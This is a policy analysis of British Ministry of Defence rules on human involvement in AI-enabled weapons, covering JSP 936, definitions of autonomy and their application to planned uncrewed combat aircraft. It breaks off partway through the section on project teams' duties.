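# British policy on human control of military AI and its application to uncrewed combat aircraft

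## What are Britain's rules, and which aircraft would they cover?

Since 2022, the United Kingdom's Ministry of Defence has had a written policy on how far the armed forces may hand decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) and what people must still do when a weapon can choose its own targets. The policy consists of three documents: a strategy, a policy statement and an internal directive. It covers AI in everything from personnel software to missiles.

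The hardest case for British policy is an armed drone that flies beside a crewed fighter and can find and attack a target itself. Before the drone's missile hits, a person has to make some decision. They could choose the individual target, or they could set only the type of target, the area and the hours of the attack, and let the drone pick the particular radar or vehicle. In its policy statement, the Ministry of Defence asks for "context-appropriate human involvement" and accepts either live supervision or limits that people set beforehand, depending on the case.

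Britain plans to buy uncrewed jets that would fly alongside its crewed fighters, under a programme named Storm Fighter. They would scout, confuse the enemy and carry missiles. They would fly first with today's Typhoon and F-35 fighters, and later with the crewed fighter that Britain, Italy and Japan are developing through the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP). That fighter will likely be named Tempest, according to the defence publisher Janes. Britain has none of these uncrewed jets in service, and the Ministry of Defence has not published an account of how one would receive permission to fire.

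The Royal Air Force (RAF) calls such aircraft autonomous collaborative platforms. The American term is collaborative combat aircraft, and British officials use both. Axios' *British robo-wingmen are "very much today's business"* (2026) reports that Luke Pollard, the minister who revealed the Storm Fighter name, promised a "guardian angel" and an "attack dog". In a *keynote speech at AGF Defence Summit* in July 2026, the Defence Secretary, Wes Streeting, described Typhoon pilots controlling five drones at a time, 500 miles ahead of their own aircraft. At that distance, a pilot would know the target only through the sensors of the drone or another aircraft.

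Weapons that attack with no human involved are already in use elsewhere. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) cites a fully autonomous Russian drone that killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented case of its kind in the war in Ukraine.

### The three documents

The Ministry of Defence published its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* on 15 June 2022 as a plan for all senior leaders in defence, who were to pass it down. The ministry wanted to become, for its size, the world's most "effective, efficient, trusted and influential" defence organisation in AI. The strategy's four objectives were to make the ministry "AI ready" through skills and data, adopt AI "at pace and scale", strengthen Britain's defence AI industry, and influence how the technology develops worldwide. The strategy also promised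 that people would keep political control of Britain's nuclear weapons, whatever use the country's strategic systems made of AI.

The ministry chose "human-machine teaming" as its default way of dividing work between people and software. It reasoned that machines are good at tasks such as processing a large data set quickly, while people are good at tasks such as judging a confused and changing situation by values like fairness. But the ministry also expected new technology to shorten decision times so much that forces would often have to respond at machine speed. A person with two seconds to approve a shot does not have time to make that kind of judgment.

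The Ministry of Defence took up that difficulty in a policy statement published the same day, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). The ministry does not rule out AI in weapons, and it would rather explore an ambitious idea than reject it at the outset. But it insists on human involvement in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. An annex contains five ethical principles, which the ministry wrote with the government's data-ethics body, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, as the unit's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022) explains. The ministry states that these principles neither alter nor replace its legal obligations.

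Only the third document, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), gives orders. It is Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, one of the ministry's internal rulebooks, not all of which are published online, according to the ministry's *Joint Service Publication (JSP)* page. Officials had issued it inside the department by the spring of 2024, according to the ministry's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024), and Part 1, which contains the directive itself, became public that November. The ministry now calls JSP 936 the "principal policy framework" for adopting AI safely and responsibly.

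In JSP 936, "must" marks a compulsory step and "should" marks good practice that staff ought to follow as far as they can. The directive binds all ministry staff at every stage of a system's life, including the scientists who first study an idea, buyers, trials units and end users of any rank. It affects companies indirectly, through the requirements that ministry teams must place on their suppliers.

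The directive's scope depends on the software, not the type of aircraft. The rules apply from the outset wherever the ministry's requirements lead to the use of AI. The Ministry of Defence gives as examples object-recognition software in surveillance equipment, learning algorithms in autonomous systems, and decision aids that allocate tasks within a mixed force of crewed and uncrewed craft. On that reading, the rules cover Storm Fighter and any AI aboard StormShroud, the radar-jamming drone that the RAF presents in *StormShroud arrival marks the future of UK Air Combat Power* as its first autonomous collaborative platform. They would also cover Tempest, even though it has a pilot, if its computers used AI to share out work among the drones.

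The ministry issued the three documents on its own authority, not through an Act of Parliament, so it can rewrite them without a vote. It has promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Automation in Military Operations* (2022) found no legislation specific to the military use of AI or automation.

### The five principles

The ministry states its ethical principles in the policy statement and repeats them word for word in JSP 936. In outline they are:

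- Human-centricity: the ministry must assess a system's effects on people, good and bad, over its whole life, and those people include the targets of military action.
- Responsibility: the ministry must establish which people answer for a system's results and by what means they control it.
- Understanding: the people who work with a system must understand it and its outputs well enough for their role, and designers must build in the means for them to do so.
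- Bias and harm mitigation: those responsible must act to reduce unintended bias and harm, including any that arises when a system learns or moves to a new setting.
- Reliability: the ministry must be able to demonstrate that a system is reliable, robust and secure.

The principle of responsibility applies most directly to armed drones. Under this principle, the Ministry of Defence accepts that the level of control will vary with the context, but calls the ability to exercise human judgement over outcomes "essential". It also forbids any deployment without clear lines of accountability. In JSP 936, the ministry expects teams to balance the principles against one another, taking military effectiveness into account.

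The drafting took more than 18 months and drew on over 100 experts, including an ethics advisory panel of academics, industry figures, campaigners and officials. The panel worked on the principles but, according to the Ministry of Defence, had no part in the policy on lethal autonomous weapons, which is the part an armed drone would test.

### Remote control, automation and autonomy

A "drone" is an aircraft with nobody on board, however it is controlled. Under remote control, a person elsewhere flies the aircraft and fires its weapons over a radio or satellite link. An automated system works with little human help but performs only pre-programmed actions. The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 describes an autonomous system as one that perceives its surroundings and chooses among several courses of action to pursue a goal people have given it. Such a system does not depend on human oversight,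 though people may still oversee it.

An automated drone sent to a valley flies the search pattern stored in its memory. An autonomous drone sent there to find air-defence radars works out its own route and may change it when a radar switches on. The ministry concedes that people may be able to predict an autonomous system's overall activity but not its individual actions.

Britain has used weapons with some of these traits for years. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology lists the Phalanx gun, one of a class of air defences that react to incoming missiles faster than a human operator can, and the Dual Mode Brimstone missile, which British forces first fired in combat in Afghanistan in 2009. Users can program Brimstone to search a chosen area, then identify, track and strike vehicles there using its own sensors. A reusable aircraft that roams for hours with several missiles would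 apply the same arrangement for longer, over a larger area and to more decisions.

In the strategy, the Ministry of Defence divided the range from manual to autonomous into five levels. The right-hand column below illustrates each level with an imaginary armed drone. These examples do not come from the ministry.

| Level | The ministry's description, in brief | What it might mean for an armed drone |
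|---|---|---|
| Human operated | A person does the work | A remote pilot flies the drone and fires its missile |
| Operator assistance | The system assists the operator | Software highlights a possible radar; the pilot does the rest |
| Task autonomy | The system carries out pre-set tasks once the operator starts them | The pilot orders a search pattern and the drone flies it |
| Conditional autonomy | The operator selects an action, which the system performs under supervision in specified conditions | The pilot orders an attack on radars inside a marked area and watches it happen |
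| Highly autonomous | The system makes independent decisions within goals that people define | The pilot orders the drone to protect the fighters, and it decides what to attack and when |

The ministry did not ban any of the five. It said only that the right degree of oversight would vary with the design, the mission and the circumstances.

A single aircraft can also operate at more than one level of autonomy. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology points out that a system may have several modes, and that only some of its functions may be autonomous. A drone could fly itself from take-off to landing and still require a human order before every shot. Much of the argument about autonomous weapons therefore concerns the "critical functions" of identifying a target and deciding to kill. Richard Moyes, a co-founder of the campaign group Article 36, gave a Lords committee a working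 description along these lines, defining them as weapons that use sensors to determine specifically where and when force is applied. The Brimstone missile arguably fits that description already.

British governments have resisted definitions of this sort. They once called a system "autonomous" only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction". Article 36's *Lords AI committee* argued that this threshold was so high that it belonged to science fiction, and that it could let far simpler weapons escape scrutiny. In 2023 a House of Lords committee proposed a lower threshold, under which a weapon would count as fully autonomous if, once activated, it could identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further intervention by an operator. In the UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024), ministers declined to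 adopt any official definition of autonomous weapons, largely because they feared that others would use it as the basis for a ban. JSP 936 therefore contains a working description of an autonomous system but no definition of an autonomous weapon.

Many people use a simpler shorthand. With a human "in the loop", the weapon cannot fire until a person approves the attack. With a human "on the loop", the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human "out of the loop", nobody intervenes after activation, which is close to what the Lords committee meant by fully autonomous.

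The phrases are useful but imprecise. Army Technology reported that witnesses to an earlier Lords inquiry found that "human-in-the-loop" can mean many things. A pilot who studies the sensor picture and a pilot who taps "accept" on every recommendation are both in the loop. A human on the loop can stop an attack only while the radio link works, and the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology warns that adversaries may try to block it. The phrases also describe only the minutes around the shot. The ministry counts limits set hours earlier as a form of human control, so a drone could be out of the loop when it fires and still, in principle, satisfy the British requirement.

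### The law underneath

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, binds Britain regardless of the Ministry of Defence's policies. The ministry lists four core principles of this law: distinction, necessity, humanity and proportionality. Necessity permits only the force that a legitimate military purpose requires, and humanity forbids causing suffering beyond what that purpose requires. The harder tests for a weapon that picks its own targets are distinction, proportionality and the related duty to take precautions.

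The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. When the target is a known type of radar, this is largely a matter of recognition, which engineers can test.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Sensors can't measure that advantage, so a person has to judge what destroying a radar, for example, is worth on that day of the campaign and weigh it against the danger to the people who live beside it.

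Those who plan or decide on an attack must do what is feasible to check the target and to choose weapons and tactics that spare civilians. They must also call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the likely civilian harm would be excessive. Facts can change while a drone is on its way, so it matters whether anyone can still contact it, or whether it can detect the change itself.

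A new weapon needs a legal review before forces use it in battle. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Britain carries out these reviews itself. Forces can lawfully use a weapon that passes, but a particular attack with it may still be unlawful.

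A weapon whose software keeps learning is harder to review legally, because once in service it may no longer behave as it did when lawyers examined it. The Lords committee asked ministers to show Parliament an effective review system for such weapons, including thresholds that would trigger a new review. The UK Government replied that Article 36 reviews are an important part of several layers of control before, during and after use.

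Rules of engagement, another of those layers, are orders that tell forces when, where and against whom they may use force in a particular operation. They can be stricter than the law. The UK Government lists them, with the chain of command, among the ways it holds people accountable for the use of weapons. The Ministry of Defence adds in JSP 936 that teams integrating AI into a larger system may need to assess how the AI affects these rules. A pilot interprets the orders in the air. If a drone selects targets itself, either engineers must turn the orders into limits in its software or a person must apply them for it. The ministry has not said publicly which it intends for Storm Fighter.

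## What does "context-appropriate human involvement" mean?

In its 2022 policy statement, the Ministry of Defence requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that can "identify, select and attack targets". The ministry gives the examples of supervising the weapon in real time and controlling it by setting its "operational parameters", the limits within which it works.

The rule applies only to weapons that perform all three steps. If software finds a radar and shows it to a pilot, who then decides whether to fire, the software has only identified a target, so the rule does not cover it. The ministry's ethical principles and the law still apply.

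The ministry wrote that involvement "could mean" live supervision or preset limits, which leaves room for other forms. It did not rank the two or explain when preset limits are enough on their own. It left that to case-by-case judgement, which it promised to make as systematically as it reviews new weapons for legality.

### Live supervision and limits set beforehand

Live supervision keeps a person in or on the loop. With control through parameters, people decide in advance what the weapon may do, and it then runs without them. The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 mentions limits of place, time and function. Suppose a commander allows a drone to attack two types of air-defence radar, inside a marked area 20 kilometres across, between two and four in the morning. The commander has decided a good deal about the attack, but has not chosen which radar the drone will hit or seen what stands next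 to it.

The ministry defends this kind of control with the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. The ship may need defences that detect the threat and fire faster than a person could react. A missile at that speed covers about 1.7 kilometres a second near sea level, so a crew that detected one 30 kilometres away would have less than 18 seconds to identify it, decide what to do and shoot it down. The ship might sink if a person had to approve the shot. The ministry concludes that live supervision can be an "unnecessary and inappropriate constraint", and that people can exert "satisfactory and rigorous" control without it.

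The example is persuasive, but it is one of the easiest the ministry could have picked. The target is a missile with nobody on board, and hardly anything civilian flies like a hypersonic weapon. The crew know what is in the sea and sky around them, and can switch the system on only when they expect an attack. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), then the UK Ministry of Defence's doctrine for drone operations, made a similar argument about the Phalanx gun. It said that an automatic response was easier to show to be lawful when a person clearly had no time to react. It also stressed that the gun's automatic modes serve only to destroy incoming rockets in self-defence, within very narrow limits.

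A weapon that searches for targets on land is a harder case. Christian Enemark, a professor of international relations, discussed the Harpy, an Israeli flying bomb, in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, his written evidence to the Lords committee on AI in weapon systems. The Harpy patrols a large area until it detects an enemy radar signal, then crashes into the source. It cannot exceed a set time or leave a set area, so people control it through its parameters, in the sense the ministry describes. Enemark still argued that it was not under meaningful human control, because it apparently has no means of sparing people who unexpectedly come close to the radar.

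A defender of the British wording could reasonably answer that the commander should choose an area where nobody lives and keep the attack short. Whether human involvement is appropriate would then depend on the size of the area, the length of the attack and the number of people nearby, and the ministry's policy gives no figures for any of these.

In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), the UK Ministry of Defence said that context includes the purpose of the system's use, its physical and digital surroundings, the likely threats, the risks from the system's own behaviour and the regulations that apply. It suggested that a fight at sea, or a high-speed air-defence system, might justify more autonomy than a fight in a complex city. This implies that more human involvement is needed where more civilians are at risk, but the Ministry set no threshold.

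### Who has to be involved, and when

The ministry counts the work of many people besides the weapon's operator as human involvement. In the 2024 reply, it includes every point in a system's life where authorised and qualified people use their judgement to "influence, direct or limit" what the system does. Before use, people test the system and train its operators. During use, they choose targets, set parameters and monitor performance. Afterwards, they investigate what happened and update the software.

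There is a good argument for this broad view. An operator with a stop button may not understand why a system is behaving as it is, and may press it too late or not at all. Engineers, however, can remove a dangerous behaviour before anyone launches the weapon. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish cite the scholar Steven Umbrello's view that, for this reason, control over design is stricter than control during use. Boardman and McNeish work at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the ministry's research agency.

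The word "involvement" excludes very little by itself, because every weapon has designers, testers and commanders. If their work counts, even a weapon that finds and attacks targets on its own for a week has had considerable human involvement.

### Does "meaningful" narrow the rule?

Annex C of the policy statement, which covers lethal autonomous weapons, uses stricter wording. In it, the Ministry of Defence opposes systems that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle" and says that the use of such weapons could not satisfy the fundamental principles of international humanitarian law. On this wording, token involvement or involvement only at the design stage is not enough.

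In JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence went further by basing its policy on "meaningful human control", which people exercise through context-appropriate human involvement. According to a footnote, the involvement must achieve this control over "the operation and effects" of the autonomous system.

On paper, this narrows what Britain allows. A pilot who receives a recommended target every two seconds and taps "accept" each time is arguably providing real-time supervision under the main sentence of the 2022 policy statement. But this should fail under JSP 936, because nobody can judge a target in two seconds and the pilot therefore has no real control over the effects. The principle of responsibility supports the same conclusion. Each system has a designated duty holder, who answers for its risks to life and should not accept responsibility for it unless satisfied that they can exercise control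 "commensurate with the various risks".

But JSP 936 does not define meaningful human control or rule out any type of weapon. It does not list acceptable and unacceptable systems, because the ministry believes compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. The ministry accepts that an idea might prove impossible to carry out ethically, but thinks it "much more likely" that a team could make it comply by following the directive, if necessary by changing the system or the wider arrangements around it. A team whose weapon fails the test therefore has a reason to change its design or how it is used before giving it up.

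Enemark had offered the Lords committee some content for the term. In Enemark's account, human control is meaningful if it:

- covers the critical functions of selecting and firing at targets
- comes in time to make a difference
- does not rest on too much trust in the AI
- allows others to blame someone fairly when things go wrong
- is part of the system's design.

Enemark and the ministry may disagree on the second item. Enemark requires that people have an opportunity to override the AI to prevent or reduce harm from a malfunction or mistake. Nobody has that opportunity once a drone is out of radio contact. Under the ministry's wording, the limits people set before the drone left may be enough control.

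### The pledge on "fully autonomous" weapons

The ministry often puts its position more simply, as in Annex C, which states that Britain "does not possess fully autonomous weapon systems and has no intention of developing them". Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* reports that the ministry was still saying this in 2026. How much this rules out depends on what "fully autonomous" means, which the ministry does not define in the policy statement.

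The UK Ministry of Defence had already made this pledge in the same words in its 2017 drone doctrine, before the policy. The doctrine did define a fully autonomous weapon, as a machine that could understand "higher-level intent", the old British test of autonomy, and decide on a course of action without depending on human oversight. The pledge therefore covered weapons that the ministry said did not exist and probably would not for many years, "if at all".

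Other definitions of an autonomous weapon were much easier to meet. Enemark noted that since 2012 the American government has called a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross adopted a similar definition in 2021. Some existing weapons fit these descriptions. Tom Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, told the Lords committee that the British phrase about higher-level intent had "rightly" drawn criticism. In oral evidence published by UK Parliament, one witness said the government appeared to be "a bit of an international outlier" in how it defined the term.

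The UK Ministry of Defence has since withdrawn its 2017 doctrine, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)*, and on the document's page it lists a general publication on air power as the successor. The working description of an autonomous system in JSP 936 keeps much of the old wording but no longer requires the system to be capable of understanding, only of acting on "high-level goal-setting provided by human operators". The ministry also used to write that the overall activity of an autonomous aircraft "will be" predictable, and now writes only that it "may be". But the new description covers autonomous systems of every kind, so it does not settle what would make a weapon "fully" autonomous.

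The pledge therefore has several possible meanings, and the same weapon can be allowed under one and ruled out under another. Under the 2017 definition, Britain may build the drone limited to a marked area, two types of radar and two hours, because it does not understand anyone's intent and so is not fully autonomous. Under the definition that the Lords committee proposed in 2023, the pledge rules out the same drone as fully autonomous, because it attacks after activation with no further human step.

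Annex C suggests another reading, in which fully autonomous weapons are simply weapons without context-appropriate human involvement. The ministry calls such weapons unacceptable immediately before it gives the pledge. On this reading, the pledge rules out the drone only if its preset limits amount to too little human involvement. This fits the rest of the policy best, but it means that the pledge adds nothing to the rule.

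The 2017 doctrine was in some ways stricter than its replacement. In it, the ministry promised that people would always control the operation of British weapons, as "an absolute guarantee" of oversight and accountability, though it accepted automatic modes if a person had set their parameters. It also said that Britain had no intention of developing armed autonomous aircraft. It reasoned that on long, complex missions the person or body with legal responsibility would have to supervise the weapon to some degree throughout. That implied a two-way data link with the aircraft, though not necessarily a continuous one. The 2022 policy statement contains neither the statement about autonomous aircraft nor the point about the data link.

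### The dispute over vagueness

Members of the UK Stop Killer Robots campaign responded to the 2022 wording in Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*. They called it significant that the government still recognised a line that machines should not cross in combat decisions, but complained that the policy lacked detail.

That September, a parliamentarian asked the ministry how it would elaborate the concept to give officials and officers guidance on which weapons, practices and uses were acceptable. Baroness Goldie (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons*, replied that officials were "currently exploring processes" for putting the policy into practice, which would include "further elaboration" of the concept. On whether particular weapons were acceptable, she pointed to Article 36 reviews by serving military lawyers, whose findings feed into the instructions for each system.

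The reply covers only part of the question. An officer whose weapon has passed legal review still needs to know how closely to supervise it on a given day. JSP 936 later supplied some of the promised detail, but it contains no scale for judging how much supervision is enough.

In December 2023, the Lords committee argued that the lack of an operational definition of autonomous weapons made it harder for Britain to form meaningful policy and take a full part in international talks. It proposed a category of "partially" autonomous weapons alongside "fully" autonomous ones, with varying degrees of decision-making autonomy in critical functions such as identifying and engaging targets. The committee conceded that human control was difficult to define, but thought that any minimum standard would have to account for the system's complexity and transparency, its operator's training, and when, where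 and for how long forces deployed it.

The UK Ministry of Defence rejected the proposed definitions, mainly because it feared they would encourage a ban. It said a ban would threaten British defence interests at the worst possible time, given Russia's war in Ukraine. It also argued that existing law prohibits the irresponsible behaviour that worried the committee.

Its best objection was that the definitions describe what a system could do at one stage of its life, whatever controls people place on it. Suppose a drone could attack by itself, but the RAF had locked it into a mode that required human approval for every shot. Supporters of a ban could still call it fully autonomous because it had the potential to attack without that approval.

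That is a fair objection to a ban based on the committee's wording, but a much weaker objection to having any definition. The ministry acknowledged that the committee was not proposing its definitions as the basis for a ban. Later in 2024, it published its own working description of autonomous systems in JSP 936, explaining in a footnote that it wanted to apply the right frameworks to them. It could likewise define a class of weapons to decide which need the closest scrutiny, without prohibiting any of them. Computer Weekly reported that the Lords disagreed about the government's approach, with some wanting much more caution and others wanting less restraint so that Britain could get ahead of its adversaries.

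The harshest criticism has come from Drone Wars UK, a campaign group that studies military drones. It first assessed the policy in *Fine words, Few assurances* (2022). By 2026, Computer Weekly reported, the group was calling the ministry's claims about AI weapons "vague to the point of meaninglessness" and arguing that nobody could know how the policy would work in practice. Its director, Chris Cole, warned that faster targeting decisions erode human oversight and will lead to more civilian deaths.

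The wording does exclude a weapon that people neither supervise nor limit, so "meaningless" goes too far. The complaint about practice is harder to answer, because neither the policy statement nor JSP 936 contains a worked example for a weapon that Britain owns. Cole's warning also points to a weakness in the word "context". The ministry treats the speed of a threat as a reason for less live supervision, so its own rule may require less supervision as war becomes faster.

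The policy may also be about to change. According to Gadget Review's *UK Military Looks At Allowing Lethal Strikes With Zero Human Intervention*, the ministry has begun reviewing how it regulates autonomous systems, amid concern that the current rules are not "fit for the current era". Gadget Review is a consumer technology site, so its report is weak evidence of what the ministry will decide.

### Turning the phrase into a test

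Government scientists have tried to make the idea measurable. Boardman and McNeish drew on four years of work by a NATO research group, and they note that their paper does not represent ministry policy. In the group's working description, people have control if they can make informed choices in time to influence an AI system, so as to bring about an effect they want or prevent one they do not want. The group built on six dimensions of control from earlier NATO work:

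- Freedom of choice: how many of the possible courses of action the person can choose from.
- Influence: how far the person can change the system's behaviour, either live or by setting limits in advance.
- Time: whether the person has long enough to take in the information, decide and act.
- Understanding of the situation: whether the person's picture of events is accurate enough for an informed choice.
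- Understanding of the system: whether the person knows what state the system is in, how good its information is and why it recommends something.
- Prediction: how well the person can foresee what the system will do in different circumstances.

Each dimension is a matter of degree, so an analyst can identify where a particular arrangement falls short. The pilot who taps "accept" every two seconds can influence the system but has no time, and probably too little understanding. Boardman and McNeish call such cases "nominal human control". They borrow another researcher's term, "moral crumple zone", for a person who is there to take the blame for a system they could not really control. A commander who sends a drone beyond radio contact may have had hours to study the situation, but once the drone has gone, they depend entirely on having predicted its behaviour correctly.

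Boardman and McNeish accept that live supervision is sometimes impossible. An enemy may jam the link, the threat may be too fast, or there may be more systems than people can watch. People may then be able to exercise control only in advance. In such cases, planners have to think through the moral and legal problems that could arise during the mission, and they can set conditions under which the weapon must abort.

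The NATO group then drafted sample engineering requirements for each dimension. One requires the system to give a trained person "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation and the system's state, predict what it will do, decide and act. Each project must replace the bracketed words with something measurable. Another requires the system to give people the information they need to understand the situation it will probably face while it is unsupervised.

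For example, a project team might require that a pilot has at least 30 seconds to study the sensor picture before approving an attack. To test the system without arguing about what "meaningful" means, the team could put pilots in a simulator, include some false targets and count how many the pilots reject. The system fails the test if the pilots accept too many.

The method does not settle who chooses the numbers. A team under pressure to field a weapon could write five seconds instead of 30 and pass its own test. Boardman and McNeish also list two unsolved problems. When several AI systems interact, people may control each one and still lose control of the whole. Because the right level of control depends on the situation, forces may also have to reassess it quickly during an operation.

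### What the wording permits and forbids

The table below applies the policy statement and JSP 936 to some typical arrangements. The ship example is the ministry's own, and the other verdicts are inferences from the text. "Permitted" means permitted by this policy only, since each attack must also comply with the law and the rules of engagement.

| Arrangement | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A person examines each target and approves each attack, with time to refuse | Permitted | This is live supervision by someone with real control |
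| A ship's defences fire automatically at incoming missiles, within limits that people have set | Permitted | The ministry gives this as a case where live supervision may be a hindrance |
| A weapon selects and attacks targets with no supervision and no limits from people | Forbidden | It has neither form of human involvement |
| Forces deploy a weapon without establishing who is accountable for it | Forbidden | The principle of responsibility rules this out |
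| A person approves attacks too quickly to check them | Unclear | A person is involved, but probably lacks meaningful control |
| A drone out of contact hunts for listed types of radar in a marked area for several hours | Unclear | People set the limits, but the policy has no threshold for area, time or danger to civilians |
| A weapon goes on learning after launch and changes how it selects targets | Unclear | The people who set its limits may no longer be able to predict its behaviour |

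## What does JSP 936 require of a project team?

Part 1 of the Ministry of Defence's directive, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), sets out how a project team must show that its design complies, and keep showing it for as long as anyone uses the system. The Ministry judges how a system does its job rather than what the job is, so a team that wants to build target-recognition software, for example, cannot simply look up whether Britain allows it.

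Suppose a team is developing software that finds mobile missile launchers in images from an aircraft's infrared camera. (The software and the numbers given for it below are invented.) The software has two modes. In advisory mode, it draws a box around a launcher on an operator's screen, and the operator decides whether to attack. In automatic mode, it sends the launcher's position straight to a weapon, within limits that people have set. Both modes use the same camera, software and weapon, but on the ministry's premise one could comply while the other fails.

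### Starting the project

The team's duties begin as soon as somebody sees a possible use for AI. The team must take legal advice at the start and identify its organisation's Responsible AI Senior Officer. Every major defence organisation must appoint such an officer to ensure that its AI projects have proper checks on ethics and responsible use. Companies need not appoint one, according to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, a law firm's summary of the ministry's 2026 handbook for AI practitioners.

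The official in charge of the project must tell this officer about the project if it is "medium or high risk". The ministry's five-step scale for ethical risk uses neither term, so a team with a "moderate" project has to guess whether the duty applies.

The team must then identify everyone the software could affect and assess the effect on each group. For the launcher software, that includes operators, maintenance staff, the launcher's crew and the drivers of lorries on the same roads. The ministry distinguishes harm from the intended military effect, so destroying a launcher does not in itself count against the project, but destroying a civilian fuel tanker does.

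Some of the early checks in JSP 936, including independent assurance of a weapon's ethics, are recommended but not required. If the AI carries major risk or worse, the team should record why it chose AI over existing technology. A large or ethically risky project should have an ethics manager and some form of independent ethics assurance. The project's safety or quality manager can also be the ethics manager, if competent and independent enough.

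Software bought from a company must meet the same standard, as the defence minister Luke Pollard confirmed in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025). The team must require the supplier to demonstrate its competence and give convincing reasons to trust any third-party code or data in the product. The ministry warns that its own staff may have to fill gaps in a supplier's evidence.

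### Rating the ethical risk

The team must carry out an ethical risk assessment at the start and repeat it whenever a change to the project could alter the risk. It must give each use of the AI an overall rating that combines how bad the harm would be with how likely it is. The rating determines who has to approve the project.

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary (a senior civil servant), or exceptionally ministers |
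| Major | A body that covers all of defence, such as the Joint Requirements Oversight Committee or the Investment Approvals Committee |
| Moderate or minor | The major defence organisation concerned, which may delegate the decision to its ordinary business processes |

The ministry's general rules on risk already require some projects to be referred to more senior officials because of their cost or their effect on the ministry's work. The ethical rating is a separate ground for referral, so the launcher software would go to the second permanent secretary if it were rated severe, even if it cost very little.

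The rating measures residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards are in place and working as intended. Suppose that, without safeguards, the software might mistake a fuel tanker for a launcher and kill the driver and people nearby, so the team rates the risk as critical. The team then adds a second sensor, keeps the weapon away from public roads and has an operator approve each attack. Assuming these safeguards work, the team rates the remaining risk as moderate, and responsibility for approval moves down from the second permanent secretary to the team's own organisation.

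It makes sense to count safeguards when scoring risk, because almost any weapon is dangerous without them. A rating that ignored them would send nearly every weapon to senior officials without showing which ones needed their attention. But the method assumes that the safeguards work, which is what an approver most needs to check. An operator who has seen the software draw 200 correct boxes may approve the next one without looking closely, and then the third safeguard adds very little. Senior officials may never examine that weakness, because the project reaches them only if the people rating it think serious risk remains.

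The ministry requires senior leaders to review the ethical risks, with advice from qualified staff, and to keep evidence for their decisions. This gives some protection against risk scores chosen for convenience. However, Part 1 does not contain the criteria for telling a "major" risk from a "moderate" one, which determines whether approval must come from outside the organisation.

The ministry assigned the assessment framework to Part 2, which the public can't read. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) helped make training cards that describe some of it. Dstl's *JSP 936* card calls Part 2 an ethical risk assessment toolkit, and its *How do you identify ethical risk?* lists a five-question primer, a library of use cases and one-page guides to consulting the people affected. These would help a team think about ethical risk, but they don't show how the team should score it.

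### Must every weapon go to the top?

The ministry singles out AI for "special attention" when it is used for "kinetic effects", meaning physical attack, or in "novel and contentious" ways. This wording does not guarantee that every AI weapon will go to senior officials.

Paragraph 89 names the two categories. The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit sets the ministry's policy on AI ethics. Under paragraph 90, "special attention applications and any AI-enabled projects and programmes" must go to the unit "where the level of ethical risk warrants top-level departmental ownership". It is unclear whether this risk condition also applies to special attention applications or only to the ordinary projects.

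If the rating threshold also applies to special attention applications, a team that rates its launcher software as moderate does not have to refer it. But this reading makes the words "special attention applications" redundant, because "any AI-enabled projects" already includes weapons.

If the condition applies only to ordinary projects, the team must refer the launcher software whatever its rating. This reading gives the special-attention category a purpose, but it fits poorly with the next sentence, in which the ministry says the duty covers "particularly" novel or contentious uses. "Particularly" suggests that some special-attention cases fall below the threshold.

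The text supports either reading, and a cautious team would refer the weapon. But the referral goes to a policy unit, which is not one of the approving bodies in the table, so a weapon rated as moderate could be referred and still be approved by the organisation that wanted it.

Another gap is that the ministry does not define "kinetic effects". Automatic mode clearly qualifies, since the software directs a weapon. In advisory mode the software only draws boxes, so a team could argue that the operator, not the AI, produces the physical effect. That argument is weak if the operator relies on the boxes to choose targets, but Part 1 does not rule it out.

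A stricter rule may exist elsewhere. The ministry attributes the special-attention category to existing policy, and removed direct references to internal policies before publishing JSP 936.

### Deciding where people have control

The team must state, for every agreed context of use, where people are involved and who is ultimately accountable. Of JSP 936's requirements, this comes closest to making teams document "context-appropriate human involvement". The launcher team might write one statement for empty desert, where a commander sets an area and the software runs in automatic mode, and another for farmland, where an operator approves each attack. If the RAF later wanted to use the software around a port, the team would have to re-examine the means of control and check that the lines of accountability still held.

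The team must also assess the software's effect on people in every mode and at every level of autonomy. It cannot assess only advisory mode, get approval and then switch on automatic mode as a minor update. The rule arguably also covers modes that the RAF has locked, if a locked mode still counts as a mode. On that reading, JSP 936 requires project teams to consider something the ministry wanted left out of the Lords committee's definitions in 2024, when it objected partly because they would count capabilities that a weapon's owners had restricted.

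The team must produce a further analysis of how tasks are divided between people and software. It must show that the system complies with the ethical principles and that people remain accountable for and in control of its effects. It must also provide evidence for the legal review and explain how people keep the system safe.

For the launcher software, the team would need to allocate at least three tasks:

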